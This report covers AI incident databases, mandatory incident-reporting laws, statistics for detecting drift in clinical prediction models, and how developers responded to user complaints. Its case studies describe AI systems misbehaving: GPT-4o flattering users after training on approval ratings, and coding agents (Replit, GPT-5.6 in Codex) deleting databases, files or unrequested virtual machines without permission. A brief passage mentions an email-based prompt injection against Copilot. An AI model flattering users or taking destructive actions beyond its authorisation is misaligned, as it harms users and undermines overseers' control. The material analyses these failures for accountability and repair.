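These two cases seem fairly typical. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. Editors had labelled 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of those were official, voluntary statements from a developer or the organisation using the system, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would change.

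The other labelled reports mostly described reactions from victims, politicians and other outsiders, or quoted a company answering a journalist. Richards and colleagues put Epic in the second group and classed its reply as shifting blame, because a spokesperson had pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves. The current guide also counts concrete action by a regulator, a court or a harmed person as a response, so responses will look more common even if developers' behaviour doesn't change.

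Some incidents led to changes, usually because someone had legal power over the organisation. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Another OECD entry, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, describes OpenAI retiring a model after eight lawsuits. OpenAI had decided to retire the model before the entry appeared, so the entry cannot have prompted the decision.

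### Do the databases count failures or news?

The main objection to these databases is that they measure what journalists write about. Mengesha and colleagues list six things that must happen before a failure becomes an entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it to others. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the failures that reached each step got past it (an invented figure), one in 64 would enter the database. A dramatic failure of a famous American chatbot is much more likely to be entered than a credit-scoring program that slowly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

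Mengesha and colleagues tested the databases on American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They then estimated the true number of these conversations from surveys, usage data and figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases behind those entries | 1 | 3 |
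| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of entries rose almost tenfold, but most were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Meanwhile, the estimated share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, because chatbot use grew faster than the harm did. The estimates are rough, since they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure grew while the risk per conversation fell. Still, anyone who relied on the count of entries would have concluded that the product was becoming far more dangerous, and might have demanded a recall of a model that was safer than the one before it.

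Duplicate reports are easier to fix than missing ones. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools instead of just answering questions. They merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help the AI Incident Database's editors match each new report to an existing incident.

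Even a careful collection depends heavily on who publishes reports. Of the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. One security blog was the first source for 75 of the 336, and excluding those would raise the figure to 31%. Kumar and colleagues warn that neither figure is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents are in use or how often they work properly.

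Missing information is a bigger obstacle to repairing a model. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds that the AI Incident Database's basic fields, such as the incident number, are complete in nearly all records. An engineer also needs details such as the model's version, its settings and which safeguards failed. Kumar and colleagues left the performance of safeguards out of their statistics because too few sources described it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect this information about their own systems but have little incentive to share it.

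Defenders can reply that the databases reveal patterns no single organisation would see. Kumar and colleagues, for example, compared their registry with InjecAgent, a standard safety test for AI agents. All 1,054 of the test's cases involve an attacker trying to trick the agent, so a developer who relied on the test would not have checked for the kind of failure seen in 92 of the registry's cases, which involved no attacker. In one of these, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

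Incident databases also allow comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checked 1,901 incidents against the risks that companies disclose to American investors, which no company could do from its own records. The comparison still reflects the databases' bias towards large, English-speaking companies. The OECD is fairly careful about this bias in its own research, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes changes in media coverage across 14 themes.

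The reply is convincing about kinds of failure but weak about how common they are. One well-documented entry is a good reason for a developer or user organisation to test its own system for the same fault. A hundred entries about a popular chatbot do not show that it is worse than a rival with ten, for the same reason that report counts in MAUDE cannot rank medical devices. Unlike ECRI's network, neither database investigates the reports it receives.

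### What software security does differently

The AI Incident Database was partly inspired by CVE, a programme that gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). But CVE is only one part of how software companies come to fix vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds one normally tells the vendor privately first. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can take over the negotiations.

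The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a reported software flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. These deadlines give reporters some power even without a regulator, because a vendor that does nothing knows its customers will find out. They also give a cooperative vendor time to prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

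Researchers already handle many security flaws in AI products through responsible disclosure. In June 2025, for instance, they showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, and Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to customers. Of the 199 records in their registry that came from responsible disclosure, only two involved real harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker. This doesn't prove that disclosure prevented harm, because researchers report vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, while an agent's own mistake tends to become known only after it has hurt someone.

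*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues for extending this approach to AI flaws in general. It supports a legal safe harbour for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety testing and a researcher who reports a flaw may lose access to the model. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in an open letter in March 2024.

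The report also calls for a way to pass each finding to everyone who may need to act. If an image generator readily produces child abuse imagery, the suppliers of its training data should check that data, and companies that build on the model should check their products. Developers of other models may have the same problem, because a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others. Bommasani and colleagues ask how much notice a developer should get before publication but do not set a deadline.

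Drift would not fit this system well. A security researcher can usually demonstrate a vulnerability with a few lines of code, but a hospital that suspects its sepsis model would need results from many patients. The vendor might also be unable to reproduce the problem, since it could come from that hospital's equipment. But secrecy is much less necessary, because no attacker can exploit a sepsis model that has started to miss cases. A coordinator could warn other hospitals on the first day and ask them to check their own figures, then give the vendor 45 days to explain what it intends to do.

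### Mandatory reports from developers of the most capable models

Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to require incident reports from the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay" for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets specific EU deadlines in days.

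| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model parameters; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious security breaches |
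| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
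| What can follow | The attorney general can seek fines for breaking the law, but the office cannot order a repair | Fines for breaking the law, apparently without a power to order a repair | The Commission can investigate, fine the developer and require it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |

Mengesha and colleagues note that the two state laws apply to only a handful of developers and do not require anyone to publish the individual reports. EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Other developers may therefore learn little from an incident unless the press also covers it. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specifically for AI.

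The laws would have made little difference to either case above. Epic's sepsis model is not a general-purpose model, so none of these rules apply to it. GPT-5.6 is the kind of model they cover, but California's law does not require a report about deleted files when nobody is hurt and the losses are far below the billion-dollar threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report to the AI Office if the loss of a company's database counts as serious harm to property, which is arguable.

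California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports directly from the public. But the same definition of an incident applies, so a programmer who has lost a month's work would still do better to complain to OpenAI.

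## When a drift signal justifies recalibration

Adverse event reports and incident databases seldom reveal a slow decline in a model's predictions, so somebody has to look for one in patients' records. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for doing so. An alarm from monitoring software is weaker evidence than it seems, and a hospital that recalibrated after every alarm could easily make a good model worse.

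### Monitoring inputs and monitoring outcomes

Input monitoring compares recent patients with earlier ones, for instance by their ages, blood tests or the brightness of their scans. Some systems also track the model's own output, such as the share of patients it flags. Both methods are quick because they don't require knowing what happened to the patients. Outcome monitoring compares predictions with what happened. It takes longer and costs more, but it measures whether the model is right.

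A change in inputs doesn't necessarily make predictions worse. If a hospital opens a ward for elderly patients, a drift test on patients' ages will raise an alarm even when the model's predictions for them are correct. Rotalinti and colleagues accept that covariate drift may leave the model calibrated well enough that it doesn't need refitting.

Input monitoring can also miss growing errors in a model's predictions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The inputs alone would have suggested only that patients were getting sicker. Only the death counts could show that the predicted risk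 had gone from about a third above the actual death rate to nearly three times that rate.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested monitoring a model without using patient outcomes. The model predicted death within two weeks, and they used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the model ranked some groups of patients less accurately afterwards. The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. Whether it raised an alarm also depended partly on the time window. It found no shift when the researchers compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, but it found one in April 2020 when they looked at two weeks at a time.

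Nobody can check a 30-day prediction against outcomes until 30 days have passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well such a model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. This is a sensible early warning, but Dolin and colleagues caution that substitute outcomes can add noise or become less reliable over time. A bad result should therefore prompt a closer look before anyone changes the model.

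### Drift as a hypothesis test

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals and manufacturers to treat each check as a hypothesis test with known error rates. For inputs, the test starts from the assumption that patients have the same mix of characteristics as before. For performance, let M₀ be the model's performance at the start, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that anyone is willing to tolerate. The two hypotheses are

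H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

and the alarm goes off only if the data would be improbable under H₀, where the drop is tolerable. Somebody has to choose τ on medical grounds, because with enough patients even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant.

Testing a model against a fixed minimum can give a different answer from comparing it with its performance at launch. If a model caught 82% of cases at launch and catches 79% now, the drop is within a tolerance of five percentage points, but the model is below a minimum of 80%.

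A drift test can raise a false alarm or miss real drift. Whoever sets up the test chooses the false alarm rate directly, often 5%. The chance of missing drift depends on the size of the drift and the number of patients, and a small hospital can do little about either.

Dolin and colleagues would test first for a change in the data, then for a drop in performance, and then for which groups of patients are most affected. This order could save a lot of work, since doctors may have to review records to establish what happened to each patient. But the first step includes a test for concept drift, which also requires patient outcomes. If a hospital skipped that test and checked only the model's inputs, it would not go on to test performance when patients' risks had changed but the inputs had not.

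### What 200 patients can show

Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk of some complication, and the true rate rises to 14%. A hospital with 200 patients expects 20 complications and sees 28. If the model were still right, the count would vary with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4.2

so 28 is about 1.9 standard deviations too high. Chance alone would produce a count of 28 or more about 4% of the time. That just passes a 5% test that looks only for too many complications, and just fails one that looks for a change in either direction.

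Across 10,000 patients pooled from 50 such hospitals, the model predicts 1,000 complications and 1,400 occur. The standard deviation is 30, so the excess is about 13 standard deviations, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The single hospital would see 28 on average at a true rate of 14%, but nearly half the time it would see fewer, and its test would then miss the drift. It would need about 550 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting this drift.

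When data are scarce, the result therefore favours whoever benefits from the test's starting assumption. Dolin and colleagues' test assumes that the model is fine, so a manufacturer could point to dozens of small hospitals that had found no significant decline. A regulator could instead ask for evidence that the drop is within the tolerance, but then few small hospitals could show this for a working model using only their own data.

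The matching recalibration is simple to calculate. It is the difference between the log-odds of the two rates:

ln(0.14 / 0.86) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.38

Adding 0.38 to each patient's log-odds turns a 10% risk into 14%. The single hospital and the pooled group would both estimate this correction, but the hospital's estimate would be much less certain. Its 28 complications are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 19%, so the right correction could be from zero to 0.8. The pooled data narrow the range to 0.32–0.44.

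Pooling creates its own problems. With 10,000 patients, a rate of 10.6% would already be two standard deviations too high, but few doctors would care about the difference. The average may also describe none of the hospitals. If half of them had a true rate of 10% and half had 18%, the pooled rate would still be 14%, and a shift of 0.38 everywhere would be wrong at all 50. Whoever holds the pooled data can check for this by counting complications at each hospital. In this example, half the hospitals would average 20 and the other half 36.

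A single recalibration shift corrects every patient's predicted risk only if everyone's odds have risen by the same factor, so somebody should check calibration separately for low-risk and high-risk patients.

### False alarms at 500 hospitals

Suppose 500 hospitals each test the model on 200 patients at the 5% significance level, and the model works perfectly everywhere. About 25 hospitals will get a false alarm in each round of testing. If they test monthly, each hospital has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

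Recalibrating on those alarms would make a correct model about as wrong as the drift did in the earlier example. Each of the 25 hospitals would have seen at least 28 complications, so each would raise its patients' log-odds by 0.38 or more.

Most alarms would still be false even if real drift had raised the true rate to 14% at 25 of the 500 hospitals. The tests would detect the rise at about 13 of those 25 and raise more than 20 false alarms at the other 475.

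A stricter test would reduce false alarms but also miss more real problems. Dividing the 5% false alarm rate among 500 hospitals would leave each with a rate of 0.01%, and a hospital would need 38 complications to raise an alarm. A hospital with a true complication rate of 14% would have that many only about 3% of the time. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is a less drastic compromise. Hospitals can also repeat the test on their next 200 patients. That would cut 25 false alarms to about one, but it would also lose nearly half of the real ones.

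A manager who gets one alarm cannot tell whether it reflects a real problem or chance, but someone who sees all 500 hospitals' results can compare the number of alarms with the 25 expected by chance. Sixty alarms in one round would be good evidence of a problem, even if no single hospital's result were convincing. This is a strong reason for hospitals to report all their test results, including those that found nothing, to the manufacturer or an independent body.

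### When treatment makes a good model look wrong

More data will not solve every problem with outcome monitoring. For example, if an alert leads to care that prevents the predicted event, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 50 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone the model flags and prevent 40 of the 50 cases in the flagged group.

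| | Without alerts | With alerts and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 50 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Alerts that look correct | 50% | 10% |
| Cases the model appears to catch | 50% | 17% |

The model is as good as before and has helped 40 people, but it appears to perform badly. If the manufacturer retrains it on these outcomes, the new version will predict only a 10% risk for such patients. With an alert threshold of, say, 30%, the alerts would stop, staff would stop giving the extra treatment, and the 40 cases would come back.

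Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large this effect can get. They took a published model based on hospital records and simulated more and more patients receiving effective treatment after an alert. The model's AUC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than random guessing, although its predictions had not changed. The 0.24 figure comes from an extreme case in which nearly every alert leads to treatment that nearly always works. They first presented this result in NEJM AI in 2025.

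They also propose a correction. It depends on the model's causal effect, CE, the change in the overall event rate that the alerts bring about. In the example the rate fell from 10% to 6%, so CE is −0.04. The true share of correct alerts is then

observed share − CE / share of patients flagged = 0.10 + 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.50

which is the original 50%. The difficulty is finding CE, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it since the model arrived. This recovered the true performance in their simulations. In a hospital, it requires the assumption that researchers have measured everything that affects both who gets treated and who gets ill, and they cannot test that. If they believed that the treatment had prevented 20 cases instead of 40, they would put the share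 of correct alerts at 30%.

The method is also limited to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital stay. It can't be used for Epic's sepsis score, which keeps updating during a stay.

Manufacturers could abuse this argument. A poor model whose alerts were right only 10% of the time, and led to useless treatment, would leave the same records as the good one in the example. The main difference would be the share of patients who deteriorated before deployment, which would be 6% for the poor model and 10% for the good one. A hospital should therefore keep its pre-deployment figure, although other changes in care can make the comparison misleading.

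A hospital could get better evidence by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note the ethical objection to doing this once staff rely on the model. Running the model without showing staff its alerts, either before launch or during a suspension, gives outcomes that the alerts have not influenced, so a suspension is a good chance to find out whether the model was really failing. While the alerts are on, the hospital can still learn something from patients who did not trigger one, because their outcomes remain a fair test as long as the model affects care only through its alerts.

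*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* favours models that estimate a patient's risk under a specified treatment. Such models might prevent the problem in future products, but they do not help a hospital interpret an alarm about the model it already has.

### Does updating help?

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of updating among these studies, reported in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using 1.74 million surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on cases from 2013, then ran two versions of each on cases from the next ten years. One version stayed locked. For the other, software monitored for worsening calibration, and when it found any, a second test selected the smallest adequate correction. The options ranged from no change to a flexible recalibration of the model's scores, and none involved retraining the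 whole model.

| Outcome within 30 days of surgery | Updates in ten years | Calibration after updating | Accuracy after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Stable | Not restored |
| Unplanned readmission | 6 | As good as at the start, or better | As good as at the start, or better |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Stable | Not restored |

So a few small corrections kept the predicted probabilities well calibrated for a decade. The accuracy column is less worrying than it looks, because accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. Only about 1% of patients died, so a program that always predicted survival would be about 99% accurate, compared with 78% for the actual model at the start.

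Updating the readmission model had a more important side effect, which was that the updated version ended up catching a smaller share of readmissions than at the start. The locked version caught a growing share over the years. Readmissions had become less common, so recalibration presumably lowered patients' scores and left fewer above the fixed alert threshold. Anyone who recalibrates a model needs to reconsider its alert threshold at the same time.

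Updating also affected groups differently. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating helped both groups without closing the gap. The model's calibration had worsened for men but not for women, who made up only 9% of cases. Updating improved calibration more for men, which left a wider gap between the sexes than in the locked model. Davis and colleagues treat this as a warning about fairness. It justifies checking each group separately, but not withholding an update that helps one group more without harming the other.

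The researchers ran these models on stored records, so nobody acted on the predictions. This makes the study a fairly clean test of recalibration, but it leaves out how treatment prompted by the predictions could change patients' outcomes.

Full retraining needs much more data than recalibration, and Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how much more in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They fitted a score to American teenagers' answers in a 2015 survey and applied it to four later surveys. About 10% of the 68,682 teenagers reported a suicide attempt in the past year. The score continued to rank teenagers well, with an AUC of about 0.85 or 0.86 throughout, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys.

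They then updated the score with between 250 and 4,000 new answers. With 250, refitting the whole score cut its AUC by about 0.04, and adjusting only the intercept beat refitting in all 50 repetitions. A sample of 250 teenagers includes only about 25 attempts, too few to relearn the weights of 14 questions. Adjusting the intercept brought calibration within limits set in advance in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 answers, and in at least 92% with 2,000. These figures come from a survey about past behaviour rather than forecasts for patients, so they are only a rough guide for hospitals.

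More frequent updating has helped elsewhere, especially when conditions were changing quickly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York. Software checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeating the check after every 500 new patients, and updated a model if the error passed a set limit. The updated models always did better than the originals. But treatments and survival were changing constantly during the first wave, which is about the best case for updating.

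In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average calibration error was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with no retraining. The predictions of the model that wasn't retrained were off by about 0.32 in log-odds, close to the shift in the worked example, so adjusting the intercept might have achieved much of the same improvement with less work.

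In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that updating a model after a detected shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. They report that updating after a shift raised AUC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but it scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the disease groups they reported. Updating after a shift may have improved AUC, but the reported gain is too doubtful to plan around.

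### What each party would need to see

These results suggest that each response needs a different standard of evidence. The figures in the table are rough and based on an assumed event rate of about 10%.

| Party | Only investigate | Recalibrate | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | One alarm from inputs, alert numbers or outcomes | About 1,000 recent local outcomes, good ranking of patients, and a check on who received treatment | Rarely justified on its own data unless it is very large |
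| Manufacturer | An alarm at one site, or more alarms than chance would produce | A pooled error larger than the tolerance and similar across sites | Worse ranking that recalibration cannot fix, with several thousand outcomes that treatment has not distorted |
| Regulator | Similar alarms at several sites or in several products | Proof that the correction works on patients whose data the manufacturer did not use to calculate it | The same proof, plus results for each main patient group and a comparison with the old version |

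The number of events matters more than the number of patients. If 10% of patients have the event, 1,000 patients provide about 100 events. A hospital would need 10,000 patients to get the same number for a complication that affects 1%.

A typical hospital should not recalibrate alone, because if it sees 200 relevant patients a quarter, it needs 15 months to collect 1,000 outcomes, and the rate may have changed again by then. It would do better to ask the manufacturer for the pooled correction and adjust it gradually as local results come in. It can still suspend the model much sooner.

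The manufacturer has the strongest statistical position if hospitals send it their outcomes, but it also needs to know which patients they treated and why. Without that information, it should be very reluctant to retrain a model whose alerts change care.

A regulator would struggle to interpret input alarms without help. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a study using retinal images, warns that outside auditors may find such methods harder to apply because they require technical knowledge of the product. Counts of predicted and actual events are much easier to interpret, so a regulator should ask for these counts from each hospital, along with the number of patients treated after an alert.

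## How AI developers have responded to user reports

The developer of a general-purpose model can change it for every user within hours, so a long delay usually means the company was slow to recognise a fault or decide how to respond. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, developers took between four days and about six weeks to finish a repair. They were quickest when they could undo a recent change, and slower when the complaints were vague or the company had reasons to leave the model unchanged.

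### Flattery from GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured answers that pleased users even when these were bad for them. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

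OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off before the update was released, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for a while but had not added a test for it to the release process. The update did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' unease. The company later called this the wrong decision.

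User approval had also helped to cause the fault. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the measure that had kept sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 on the older measures and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

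Users supplied both the ratings that encouraged the flattery and the complaints that exposed it. They could do both because a thumbs-up applies to one answer, while constant praise becomes tiresome or alarming only after many. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer that monitored only approval ratings could have mistaken this fault for an improvement.

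OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, an American medical device manufacturer has 30 days to report a serious injury.

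This fault was easy to repair because the update was only days old and OpenAI could return to an earlier version that worked acceptably. OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure. VentureBeat (2025) describes criticism from users, AI experts and former executives, and Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. It is unclear from this case how quickly OpenAI would have acted if the complaints had drawn less attention.

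OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy and deception, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so many users presumably did not know why ChatGPT was behaving differently.

### Claude Code gets worse

Claude Code is a tool from Anthropic, another large AI developer, that lets its Claude models write and edit software on a user's computer. In March 2026 users began to complain that its work had got worse. Anthropic started investigating early that month but did not fix the last fault until 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the decline to three changes to the software around the models. The models themselves had not changed.

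Anthropic made one of these changes deliberately. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was only slightly worse on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. The trade-off between speed and quality had no correct answer, and Anthropic took a month to accept that its users preferred slower, better work.

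A change to Claude Code on 26 March contained a software bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead it kept discarding reasoning at every later step, so the model had less and less record of why it had done things and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster. The company fixed it on 10 April.

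On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, staff removed individual lines of the instructions and ran a wider set of tests, and one test showed that the new instruction had reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

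The complaints were confusing because each change affected different people at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. At first Anthropic could not reproduce the faults or distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Some of its staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Even in tests of the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the forgetting bug in most sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause.

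A customer would have had little chance of proving the 3% drop. A team whose success rate fell from 80% to 77% of tasks would need about 3,200 tasks from before the change and 3,200 from after it to have a 90% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided 5% test. Anthropic could run large tests and remove one line at a time. A device manufacturer has the same advantage over a single hospital. But Anthropic still needed complaints to know that it should look, and it says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

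Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier replies. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's explanation that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

The Decoder connects the episode with an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models and that it made the changes to address slow responses, users' costs and long-winded answers. But all three changes were meant to reduce how much text the models processed or produced, which would normally save Anthropic money too. A company that saves money this way has some incentive to doubt complaints about quality, much as a medical device manufacturer has some incentive to blame the doctor when a device fails.

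### Files deleted by GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Users then complained about Sol, the most capable of its three versions, when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* names two of the people affected. Matt Shumer, an investor, said the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Days later, Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, said it had deleted his entire production database, the live data behind a product.

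OpenAI described this danger before the model's general release, in a preview of its safety report. The final version, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives an example from inside the company. A user had authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

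OpenAI's tests suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. The absolute rate was low, and OpenAI advised people to supervise the model, especially on long tasks. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful about overwriting data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid the problem without them. Sol did slightly worse at leaving data alone, but the gap disappeared when the test also counted whether it finished the task. It is unknown whether the missing instructions contributed to the later deletions.

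By 16 July OpenAI had confirmed "a handful" of deletions and blamed most of them on a mix-up between the user's home folder and a temporary one. Software finds the home folder through a setting called HOME. If an attempt to point HOME at a temporary folder fails, the clean-up command that follows erases the home folder instead. In most cases Codex had full access, with no sandbox to restrict what it could change and no automatic review of its actions.

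This establishes that the model deleted files it should have left alone and one way it did so, but not how often this happened. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but did not say how many tasks people had run with full access. The explanation also fits Shumer's missing files better than Lemos's missing database, because a production database is often outside anyone's personal folder.

It is only partly fair to blame users for giving Codex full access. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they turned it on because Codex struggled to create files inside the sandbox. Another says that Codex, running GPT-5.4, deleted about 700 gigabytes from the computer when it was supposed to tidy a project folder. OpenAI has not confirmed these accounts, and the cause may have been different. But if they are accurate, users were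 reporting similar damage four months before GPT-5.6 came out. OpenAI knew of the general risk by then, because it had warned in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that a simple request to clean a folder can lead to a destructive command.

OpenAI made a fuller fix in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists the measures as an instruction not to reuse names such as HOME, stronger automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and more safety training for the models. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (20 August 2026) adds that Codex now verifies what a deletion command will remove before running it.

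Nothing suggests that OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.6 in the meantime. That may have been reasonable if the deletions were as rare as it believed, because withdrawing the model would have deprived most users of a useful tool to prevent a few accidents. OpenAI could instead have disabled full access for everyone until the new checks were ready. Users would have lost much less that way, though it would still have disrupted people whose work did not run properly in the sandbox.

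The new checks may not cover every kind of destructive action. One user, lasertiger, claims in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that asking a later model, GPT-6 Sol, to restart a server led to more than $10,000 of damage. This account is unverified.

### How prompt were they?

The table counts days from the full rollout of each change or model. Acknowledgement means a published explanation from the company or a senior employee, although staff may have replied to individuals sooner.

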